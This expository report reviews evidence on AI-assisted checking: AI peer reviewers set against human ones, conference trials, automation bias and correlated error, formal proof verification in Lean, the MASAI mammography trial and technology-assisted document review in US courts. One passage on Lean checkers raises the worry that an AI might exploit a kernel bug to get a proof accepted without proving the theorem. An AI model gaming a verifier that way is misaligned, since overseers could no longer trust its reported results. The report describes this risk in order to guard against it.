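GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer by a statistically significant margin on the combined measure in the last column. The other two models did not differ significantly from the best human. All three made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important.

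The combined measure is a share, which favours short lists. Human reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average and AI reviews 4.2. For the best humans' criticisms, 544 ratings met all three conditions, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. An editor who replaced the best reviewer with GPT-5.2 would therefore get a higher proportion of good points but only about half as many. The limit of five criticisms explains some of this shortfall. In a follow-up benchmark, raising the limit to fifteen let a later model, GPT-5.4, recover 42 percent of the humans' best criticisms instead of 27 percent, while its own criticisms stayed just as reliable.

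GPT-5.2's lead also depends heavily on the significance ratings, on which the scientists agreed least. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86 percent of the time but on its significance only 60 percent. The AI criticisms came in a fixed format of claims, quotations and comments, so the scientists could probably tell which were machine-written.

On average, one AI reviewer raised 27.1 percent of the points that a given human reviewer had made, about the same as a second human (25.8 percent). The AI reviewer was much more likely than a second human to comment on the same part of the paper (64.2 percent against 43.8 percent), but it often made a different criticism. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing that any human had raised, and 82 percent of those were correct.

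Together, the three AI reviewers missed about 41 percent of the human criticisms that met all three conditions. Three new human reviewers would probably miss many of them too, since human reviewers' criticisms overlap so little, but the study did not measure that.

The scientists' written comments described 16 recurring weaknesses of the AI reviewers. The most common was ignorance of what a field considers normal. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis, although experiments at CERN routinely keep that material internal. The AI reviewers also often reported something as missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias, but the manuscript included an equation correcting it and several lines of explanation. The AI reviewers did best at laborious checks,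 such as testing statistical assumptions and comparing the text with the code. One scientist admitted to not regularly checking code because it "would consume a substantial amount of time."

These models are about a year old, so current ones may do better. The study also has a more basic limit that newer models would not remove. The ratings show who wrote better criticisms, but all 82 papers eventually appeared in the journals, so the study could not test who would have stopped an unsound paper.

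### AI feedback and AI reviews at live conferences

Three large conferences have tested AI help during real reviewing. The first, at ICLR 2025, gave reviewers feedback on reviews they had already written. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. A system of five language models prompted reviewers to make vague comments more specific, pointed them to passages that answered their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. By design, it did not suggest new criticisms.

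Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 percent of those in the control group. Two researchers compared old and new versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. Those cases came only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60 percent of the suggestions, so the result reflects the effect of the feedback when reviewers used most of it. The conference accepted 32.3 percent of papers in the feedback groups and 30.8 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that AI can get reviewers to explain themselves more clearly, but little evidence of whether it helps them find faults, because the system kept to points the reviewers had already made.

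In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), the AAAI conference's organizers report that all 22,977 papers in full review at AAAI-26 received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human reviews. Each AI review cost less than $1, and OpenAI donated the computing. The AI reviews gave no scores, but senior committee members could use them when deciding which papers would advance to the second round.

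The conference then collected 5,834 survey responses, each about one review. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for finding technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising new points. They also thought that AI reviews contained more technical errors and focused more on minor issues. Among committee members, 47 percent agreed that the AI had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught.

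Only 13.8 percent of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. Most of the 1,434 committee responses about AI reviews came from ordinary reviewers, and only 129 came from the senior committee members and area chairs who make the recommendations. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no control group for estimating how many decisions would have been different without one.

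*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized comparison of two reviewing policies at ICML 2026, one that banned AI and one that allowed limited help. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the conference randomly assigned 1,686 to the ban. It accepted 27.0 percent of these and 26.5 percent of the rest, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviewers whom the conference had randomly assigned to different policies also scored the same 940 papers, and the two groups' average scores differed by only 0.002 points.

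This result measures the effect of the assigned policy, which many reviewers ignored. The detector Pangram classed 48 percent of reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, against 35 percent where the conference allowed AI help. If the policy changed what people did in only 13 reviews out of 100, even a large effect in those reviews would barely change the average. The margin of error on the score difference is about 0.07 points, so a shift of roughly half a point in the affected reviews could go undetected. The gap was larger in a follow-up survey, where 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban and 91.5 percent of those under the other policy said they had used AI. On those figures, an undetected shift could be no more than about a tenth of a point.

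Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. About half of the difference in ratings disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. They cite an earlier experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. Readers may therefore give higher ratings to reviews that only look more thorough, and the AAAI survey also relied on readers' ratings.

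AI feedback can also reach authors before anyone reviews their work. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 31,020 arXiv manuscripts, in which AI feedback raised the rate of revision within a month by 12.55 percent. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) cites pilots at ICML and the theoretical computer science conference STOC, where 35.4 percent of theory-paper authors said the AI had found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. If these repairs are real, they reduce the share of defective submissions without the institution having to change its standard.

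### Tests with known errors

None of the conference trials can show whether reviewers stopped more bad papers, because nobody knew which papers were bad. Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by having a language model insert one fault into each of 783 copies of papers from the previous year's AAAI conference. The AAAI review system identified 64 percent of these faults, while a single request to the same kind of model identified 43 percent. The system did best on faults of correctness (76 percent) and worst on faults in how a paper presented its significance (45 percent).

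Human reviewers did not take this test, so it cannot show whether the system matches them. The human baseline may be low. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. That is a single experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that human review caught most errors. The AAAI test is also weak because a language model both invented the faults and judged whether the review had found them. Faults that a model readily invents may also be unusually easy for a model to spot.

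*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents as code reviewers on 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were found only afterwards. The researchers gave the agents each change as it stood at the time, without saying that it contained a bug, and counted a success if one of an agent's top five comments identified the bug.

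The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those that were not caught in review. Overall it found 71.9 percent, compared with 47.7 percent for a model released about five months earlier. The 64.2 percent figure is among the strongest evidence that AI-assisted checking could exceed the old standard in one respect, because these were real bugs that had passed whatever review the projects gave them.

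The result is still a best case because the projects were popular and well maintained. Detection rates fell by up to 25.5 percent in two large private codebases at a company, where more bugs depended on knowledge from outside the changed lines. Descriptions written by the code's authors misled some agents. The test also excludes bugs that nobody has found and does not count false alarms. Even when one of five comments is useful, somebody must act on it to stop the bug.

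Yang and colleagues also found that humans were better than agents at catching maintainability problems, while agents were better at catching severe bugs. A team that relied on agents alone would probably catch more crashes but let through more code that is hard to maintain.

### When people read the AI's review first

Many institutions plan to keep a human reviewer and give them an AI review to work from. Whether this combines the abilities of both depends on how the person responds to the AI review. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. It can make people accept the system's wrong findings and overlook problems it did not flag. *Anchoring* is the influence of early information on later judgements. For example, a reviewer who would have given a score of 4 might give a 5 after seeing a suggested score of 7.

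Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted faults in small programs and had 29 developers complete 72 reviews of them. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from a review by ChatGPT, and a third from a list of all the planted faults, which the researchers presented as the work of an AI.

On average, the developers kept 89 percent of ChatGPT's findings. With its help, they reported 11.8 problems per review instead of 7.7, but the additional ones were mostly minor. In both groups, the typical review included half of the planted faults. ChatGPT's reviews already included 42 percent of those faults, so the developers who started from them added very little.

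Two independent searches should have done better. If one finds 42 percent of the faults and the other finds 50 percent, together they should find about 71 percent. ChatGPT may have found the same easy faults that people would have found without it. But the developers' comments suggest that those who started with ChatGPT's review also searched less widely. Their reviews covered 371 different lines of code in total, compared with 484 for reviews that began without help. Reviewers who worked unaided also differed more from one another in where they looked.

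The experiment had only 24 reviews in each group and used a model much weaker than today's. A better model would find more of the faults itself, so reviewers would miss less by searching more narrowly, but they would still be less likely to find whatever it missed. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after reviewers have written their own comments.

Developers may prefer to see an AI review at the start, even though this is more likely to anchor their judgment than asking the AI questions as they work. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers tried a tool of each kind. They generally preferred the one that presented its review at the start, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

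The AI review did not save time in Tufano and colleagues' experiment either. Even developers given a complete list of the planted faults took about as long as those without help, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI reviewer in industrial use, also found no conclusive saving. The number of human comments per pull request did not fall significantly, and pull requests took longer to close, perhaps because developers were fixing what the tool had found.

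In the ICML survey, by contrast, 76 percent of the paper reviewers who had used AI said it saved them time, and 12.5 percent said it made reviewing take longer. Both results could be right. The developers had to verify a list of alleged faults, whereas ICML's reviewers mostly used AI to polish their writing and understand the paper, which saves effort without adding claims to check. But the survey relied on reviewers' own estimates, and only a small minority of ICML's reviewers answered it.

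Of the ICML respondents who used AI, 84 percent said they read and verified its output very or extremely carefully. Like the surveyed developers who checked AI comments, they could still have missed faults the AI did not mention. One respondent said they were sometimes "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment."

Neither the survey nor the code experiment measured how often people accept a false finding. Tufano and colleagues gave one group a perfect list and another ChatGPT's output, but gave no group a list with deliberate mistakes. A better experiment would use an AI review that omits some planted faults and reports some false ones, and would compare reviewers who see that review first, last or never. It would measure both forms of automation bias.

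### When two checks miss the same things

A second check is most valuable when it fails on different items from the first. Suppose that two checks each miss 20 percent of defects. If their misses are independent, both fail on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If they miss exactly the same defects, both fail on 20 percent, and the second check adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

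m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is the share that each check misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m at 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the two checks together miss 12 percent, three times as much as independent checks would. This is *correlated error*, and it can make a system with several layers of review look much safer than it is.

The bugs that Yang and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate of the correlation between human and machine misses. People missed 50 percent of the bugs, a figure that follows from how the researchers chose them, and the best agent missed 28.1 percent. If these misses were independent, both would have missed 14 percent of the bugs. Both missed 17.9 percent, which implies a correlation of about 0.17. Bugs that are hard for people are evidently somewhat harder for machines too, but the two still complement each other well. Because the people and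 agents made their findings separately, the estimate excludes any anchoring, which would raise the correlation.

Two AI reviewers probably miss more of the same problems than two independent reviewers would. Yang and colleagues found that using several agents instead of one improved detection by only 4.7 percent, at more than five times the cost. Independent agents should have improved detection much more, although a final step that merged the agents' findings may have discarded some good ones.

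*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports the comparison cited earlier, in which 21 percent of pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers matched, against about 3 percent for two humans. The gap is partly due to the AI reviewers' shorter lists. If two reviewers make five points each and share one, one pair in 25 matches. If they make ten each and share two, they still share a fifth of their points, but only one pair in 50 matches. After adjusting for the average length of the lists, AI reviewers still overlapped roughly three times as much as humans.

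Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found similar uniformity in the wording of reviews. They generated AI reviews of 60 ICLR papers and measured how close the texts were in meaning and language. AI reviews were more alike than human ones, both for the same paper and across different papers. The same generic question often appeared in a model's reviews of unrelated papers. The correlation between the scores of two AI reviewers was 0.49, compared with 0.15 between AI and human scores.

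Their study also found that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did. That is weak evidence that humans judge papers better, because the area chairs who made those decisions were reading the human reviews. The low correlation between AI and human scores is also weak evidence of that, because human scores are noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, each rejected about half of what the other accepted.

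Newer models agree less about which papers are best. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI reviewers rate 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. Correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, and average ratings on a ten-point scale from 3.95 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to more than 8 for the most generous reviewers. AI reviewers may therefore notice many of the same things but weigh them differently. A conference that adopted a single model would also be choosing an acceptance threshold, and papers that model rejected might have done well with another.

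These measures compare the content of reviews, but correlated error depends on whether reviewers miss the same errors, which researchers can measure only on work with known faults. Two reviewers could write very similar reviews and miss different errors, or write quite different reviews and both miss the mistake that invalidates the paper.

### Whether AI reviewers favour AI-written work

A shared preference would be especially serious if it made AI reviewers lenient towards the machine-generated work flooding institutions. Leysen and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviewers rated papers written by language models higher than papers written by people, but evidence from real conferences points to another explanation.

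In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and that AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones. This made AI-assisted reviews seem particularly kind to AI-assisted papers, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers took paper quality into account.

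This leniency would still be a problem for an overloaded conference if AI help causes it, because it would lower the threshold for every weak paper, whoever wrote it. But lenient reviewers may simply use AI more, which could also explain the higher scores in ICLR's AI-written reviews. The ICML trial, which assigned policies at random, found no difference in average scores, and that fits the second explanation somewhat better. However, many of its reviewers did not comply, and the reported comparisons do not separate weak papers from strong ones.

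Authors can also raise an AI reviewer's scores by changing how a paper reads without improving the research, as Baumann and colleagues found.

Leysen and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers rate a paper differently depending on what it says about AI use. They changed only the statement about AI use in each of 150 papers and collected 23,652 reviews. Ratings did not differ significantly when the statement said that the authors had used AI for writing, code or research advice. All six reviewers gave lower ratings on average when it said that AI had done everything. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' supervision.

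In a simulation where one AI reviewer made the decisions, disclosing that kind of agent use raised an accepted paper's chance of rejection by 8 to 18 percentage points in the cases where the rating penalty was statistically significant. The study tested only one wording for each level of AI use, and its statement about agents was blunter than most real ones. Still, the research in each paper was the same whatever the disclosure said. A conference that relied on such a reviewer and required honest disclosure would give authors a reason to understate the AI's role.

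## Mathematical proof and breast screening: machine checking tested against the old standard

Few of the experiments on AI reviewers could show whether a new check stops as many errors as the old one, because nobody knew where all the errors were. Missed errors are easier to find in mathematics and breast screening. A computer can check every step of a proof that exhausted its human referees, and many of the cancers that radiologists miss cause symptoms within a couple of years.

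### The proof that referees could not finish checking

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills π/√18, or about 74 percent, of the space. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. It combined a long text with three sets of computer code. The first listed every form a counterexample could take, the second ruled those forms out, and the third proved a large number of inequalities.

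The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, appointed twelve referees. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that they worked for years until they were exhausted and quit. Every assertion they checked in detail proved essentially correct, and they were strongly convinced that the approach was sound, but they could not reliably check every step. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the full proof appeared in 2006 without complete certification from the referees.

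Around the same time, the *Annals* changed its written standard for computer-assisted proofs. Under the new policy, the journal might not check the computer part line by line, but would examine how the authors had guarded against errors. A single very long proof had exceeded the journal's reviewing capacity, as a flood of ordinary papers might, and the editors openly accepted a less thorough check of part of the work.

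### How a proof assistant works

In 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to have computers verify the whole proof. It used *proof assistants*, programs in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. A small trusted component, the *kernel*, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. The kernel of HOL Light, the project's main proof assistant, has ten rules, three axioms and a few hundred lines of code.

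Nothing outside the kernel needs to be trustworthy. An expert, a student or an AI model can propose a step, and the kernel rejects it if it doesn't follow. A longer proof takes more computing time, but the kernel checks the millionth step as strictly as the first. Checking the main part of Flyspeck takes about five hours on a laptop, and checking the inequalities takes about 5,000 processor hours.

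The kernel cannot tell whether the formal statement says what mathematicians meant, so people have to read it. Hales and colleagues therefore kept theirs short. Take balls of radius 1, and let N(r) be the number of ball centres inside a sphere of radius r. The formal statement is that every packing has some constant c such that, for every r of at least 1,

N(r) ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the sphere has volume 4πr³/3, so the balls fill roughly N(r)/r³ of it. Dividing both sides of the inequality by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r approaches zero as the sphere grows. A mathematician can confirm that this is Kepler's claim without reading any of the half-million lines of proof.

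Small slips in the statement of a theorem can be serious. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but in Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, the natural numbers include zero. A version that covers all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that slip when nobody could prove the statement. A slip that made the statement too weak would be more dangerous, because Lean's kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

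### What Flyspeck found

The project finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years. Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the published proof of the "main estimate", the most technically challenging part of the text. The referees had been right that the theorem was true, but the formal check was stricter than theirs.

The comparison isn't exact, because Hales rewrote the proof to make it easier to formalize. The project verified the new version, and Hales and colleagues say they cannot assert that the original is free of errors. Some of the small errors may have been in the new text, so their number does not measure how many errors the referees missed. The formal check also had a gap. Part of the work ran in a second proof assistant, and someone translated its result by hand and added it to HOL Light as an assumption. Hales calls this translation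 the project's weakest link.

### Formal checking of AI-produced proofs in 2026

No journal could spend 20 work-years verifying each theorem, but AI has removed most of that labour. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Anthropic's AI formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers.

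AI has also produced many more proofs to check. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. About 45 percent came with Lean code. Three of the manuscripts without Lean code were later retracted because of a sign error.

Buzzard lists four questions to ask before relying on AI-written Lean code:

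- Does the formal statement match the written one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

When he wrote in November, nobody had yet answered all four questions for many of OpenAI's papers, though he had no reason to expect failures. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could wrongly assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

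The formal proof can also differ from the written one. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came with a written proof and a Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written argument. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a reader can't assume that the written argument is sound.

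The most thorough check so far was of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, which was made with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

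They used several checkers because a kernel can have bugs. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, which raised the worry that an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this unless asked. Checkers written by different people in different programming languages are less likely to share a bug. Two of those used on the Riemann proof, including Breitner's own, have also been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is consistent.

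| Result in 2026 | Formal check | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 13 million lines of Lean | Whether the code has further use, as the theorem was not in doubt |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Lean proof released with the result | Whether the written proof is sound |
| Classification of finite simple groups (the company Axiom) | Lean proof of a known theorem | Whether about 5,600 lines of definitions say what mathematicians mean |
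| OpenAI's October papers | Lean code for about 45 percent | The main theorem of some of these papers, and all of the rest |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | All four of Buzzard's questions answered | How the proof works |

Checking the statement can be a large job. Mathlib already had what was needed to state the Riemann hypothesis, but it lacks some definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture, so one formal statement of that problem relies on more than 10,000 additional lines. For the finite simple groups, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

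AI can also help people check ordinary written proofs. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague of the mathematician Alessandro Masullo posted Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, several people using different AI models reported problems within about eight hours. It is unclear whether the expert had already noticed these problems, so this is only weak evidence that AI speeds up checking.

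### What mathematicians still ask of people

The *Annals* now requires a declaration of AI use with every manuscript. Under its *Submission Guidelines*, authors should describe any idea or proof that came from AI and say where it appears, and human authors must take full responsibility. Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that all journals and conferences in the field should require detailed disclosure.

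In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians concluded that formal proof should supplement existing practice. They said that authors whose roles are not clearly divided should understand their paper in detail, and that no formal or AI-based check replaces their responsibility for it. Nobody yet understands the Riemann proof in detail.

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, makes separate recommendations for proofs that nobody understands. The AI company should formalize them as far as possible and state clearly what it has formalized. If it releases many results at once, it should also say how many comparable problems its models failed to solve. And it should help pay for the work of understanding the proofs.

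The Association for Human Mathematics raised a broader objection to the Riemann proof in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), arguing that no human could claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities have answered the doubt about correctness and publicly stand behind their verdict, but the complaint about understanding remains.

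Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who are generally optimistic about AI, share part of this concern in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026). They argue that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. When the company Math Inc. used AI to formalize a result on sphere packing in eight dimensions, mathematicians already working on it found cleaning up the code more trouble than starting again. DeMillo and Lipton go further, calling OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution" because mathematicians lack the attention to read and absorb so many papers.

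DeMillo and Lipton's argument is stronger for understanding than for correctness. Formal checking exceeds the old standard for correctness, as long as people confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. It also saves referees the effort of verifying each step, but they used to learn a proof's ideas while looking for errors, and they judged whether the result was important. A journal that relied on formal checking alone would lose both that understanding and that judgment.

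### The MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that a shortage of experienced readers makes this hard to sustain in several countries. The case matters because researchers measured whether a less labour-intensive check still found cancers early, although the images were not machine-generated and AI did not cause the pressure on radiologists.

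The trial, called MASAI, randomly assigned women in Sweden's national screening programme to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, it involved 105,934 women. For about half of them, a commercial AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also gave the radiologists decision support.

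The first results, published in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023, showed that AI support cut the reading workload by 44 percent. If double reading means two readings per woman, about 88 percent of women in the AI group had only one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that this interim analysis covered 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the researchers concluded only that detection had not declined. A later analysis in *The Lancet Digital Health* found rates of 6.4 with AI support and 5.0 without, a 29 percent increase, with no significant rise in false positives.

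Finding more cancers is not necessarily better, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, and their rate is a key indicator of a programme's quality. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the final results.

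| Measure | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (implied by the other figures) | about 1.6 | about 1.8 |
| Sensitivity: share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rates imply roughly 82 cases in the AI group and 94 in the other, so few that the true effect could be anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to show that the new check was not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. It succeeded, but it did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, as ecancer's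 *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity also rises when screening finds harmless tumours. Screening with AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. The remaining 1.2 might have turned up at a later screening, or might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the more favourable view, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next round of screening could help settle this, since fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group if AI had found them earlier.

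Among the cases so far, MASAI comes closest to restoration. The new check caught the same kind of error about as well as the old one or better, and a radiologist still read every image. The trial tested triage and decision support together, so its results don't isolate the effect of triage. It measured radiologists working with the AI system, so the results include the effect of any tendency to trust the system too much. They apply to one AI system in one country, and a new version of the software could perform differently.

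### What made these comparisons possible

In both fields, people agree on what counts as an error. An inference either follows from the rules or doesn't, and a biopsy can confirm a cancer. Peer reviewers often lack such agreement. In the study described earlier, two scientists rating the same criticism of a paper agreed on its significance only 60 percent of the time. Mathematicians also have no mechanical way to check whether a result is important.

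Errors can also come to light without the check. Interval cancers appear when women fall ill, no matter who read their mammograms. The flat revert rate at the software company is a weaker measure because teams revert code for only some kinds of fault. When errors do not surface on their own, people can look for them, as lawyers do in discovery by reading a sample of the documents that software has set aside.

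Researchers must then compare the two checks directly. MASAI assigned women to its two groups at random, so the groups differed only by chance, which no before-and-after study of code review or journals can guarantee. Tumours also don't adapt to the way radiologists read scans, an advantage that would be hard to reproduce outside screening. Authors can learn what earns a good review from an AI, so a journal would have to repeat its comparison as submissions changed.

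The comparison also has to be large if serious errors are rare. Fewer than 2 women in 1,000 had an interval cancer, and the estimate was imprecise even with more than 100,000 participants. A journal that publishes a few hundred papers a year could not detect a similar change by counting retractions. It would have to plant errors in test manuscripts or pool results with many other journals.

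## Court rulings on machine review of documents

US judges began ruling in 2012 on software that lawyers use to sort documents for a lawsuit. They now accept machine review as routine, but they disagree about how much evidence of its accuracy the opposing side may see.

### The duty to produce documents

A party that receives a document request must make a reasonable search and hand over whatever is relevant, except privileged material such as confidential legal advice. Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign the response, certifying that, after a reasonable inquiry, the lawyer believes it follows the rules and has no improper purpose. The signature does not certify that the search found everything. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck pointed out in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe & MSL Group* (2012) that no lawyer could honestly certify that in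 a case with more than three million emails.

This arrangement has a conflict of interest that peer review mostly lacks. The side that searches the documents may benefit if it misses a damaging email, and the other side sees only what the searching side hands over.

Computing made it unaffordable to read every document in a lawsuit. *Da Silva Moore* was a sex discrimination case against the advertising group Publicis and its US public relations subsidiary, MSL. MSL estimated that reviewing and producing each document would cost $5, or about $15 million for three million emails. Keyword searches helped, but the word "training" alone returned 165,208 hits, many of them irrelevant. In a 2026 dispute with LinkedIn, two people's files held about 800 gigabytes. AI-written messages and reports now add to such collections, but email and cheap storage had made them too large to read years before large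 language models existed.

The rules have adapted to this volume. Since 2008, Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let a party that accidentally hands over a privileged document keep the privilege if it took reasonable precautions and promptly tried to correct the mistake. A court can also order that such accidents never forfeit the privilege. These protections give lawyers less reason to reread every document for privilege. Judges could already limit excessive requests, but a 2015 amendment to Rule 26 made proportionality part of the definition of what a party may request. Judges weigh factors such as the amount at stake, the parties' resources, and whether the burden of a search outweighs its likely benefit.

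### How technology-assisted review works

In the form of technology-assisted review (TAR) that Peck described in 2012, senior lawyers mark a few thousand documents as relevant or irrelevant. The software learns which features go with each decision and predicts how the lawyers would mark the rest, often as a score from 0 to 100. The lawyers mark more batches until the software's predictions closely match their decisions, then use the scores to decide which documents to read. In Peck's illustration, documents scoring above 50 might include 97 percent of the relevant ones but make up only a fifth of the collection, and the lawyers might leave everything below 15 unread.

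Generative AI works from a prompt in which lawyers describe the case and what counts as relevant, so it does not need those training examples. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* describes one such product, Relativity aiR, which gives a recommendation, supporting passages, and a written reason for each document. Relativity, which sells the product, recommends testing the prompt on documents that people have already reviewed.

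Lawyers judge both kinds of software by the same three measures. *Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the review finds. *Precision* is the share of the selected documents that are relevant. *Elusion* is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant.

Suppose a party reviews a million documents and produces 100,000, of which 90,000 are relevant. Precision is 90 percent. A sample of the 900,000 discarded documents suggests that 1 percent are relevant, so the review missed about 9,000. Then

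recall = 90,000 / (90,000 + 9,000) = 90.9%

The elusion figure is uncertain because it comes from a sample. In *Da Silva Moore* the parties settled on a sample of 2,399 documents. If 1 percent of a sample that size is relevant, or about 24 documents, the true elusion rate could be from about 0.7 to 1.5 percent, and recall could be from 87 to 94 percent. The people who read the sample also make mistakes, and careless checking of the discards makes the software look better than it is. If they overlook one relevant document in five, elusion appears to be 0.8 percent and recall 92.6 percent.

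### *Da Silva Moore* and the first approval

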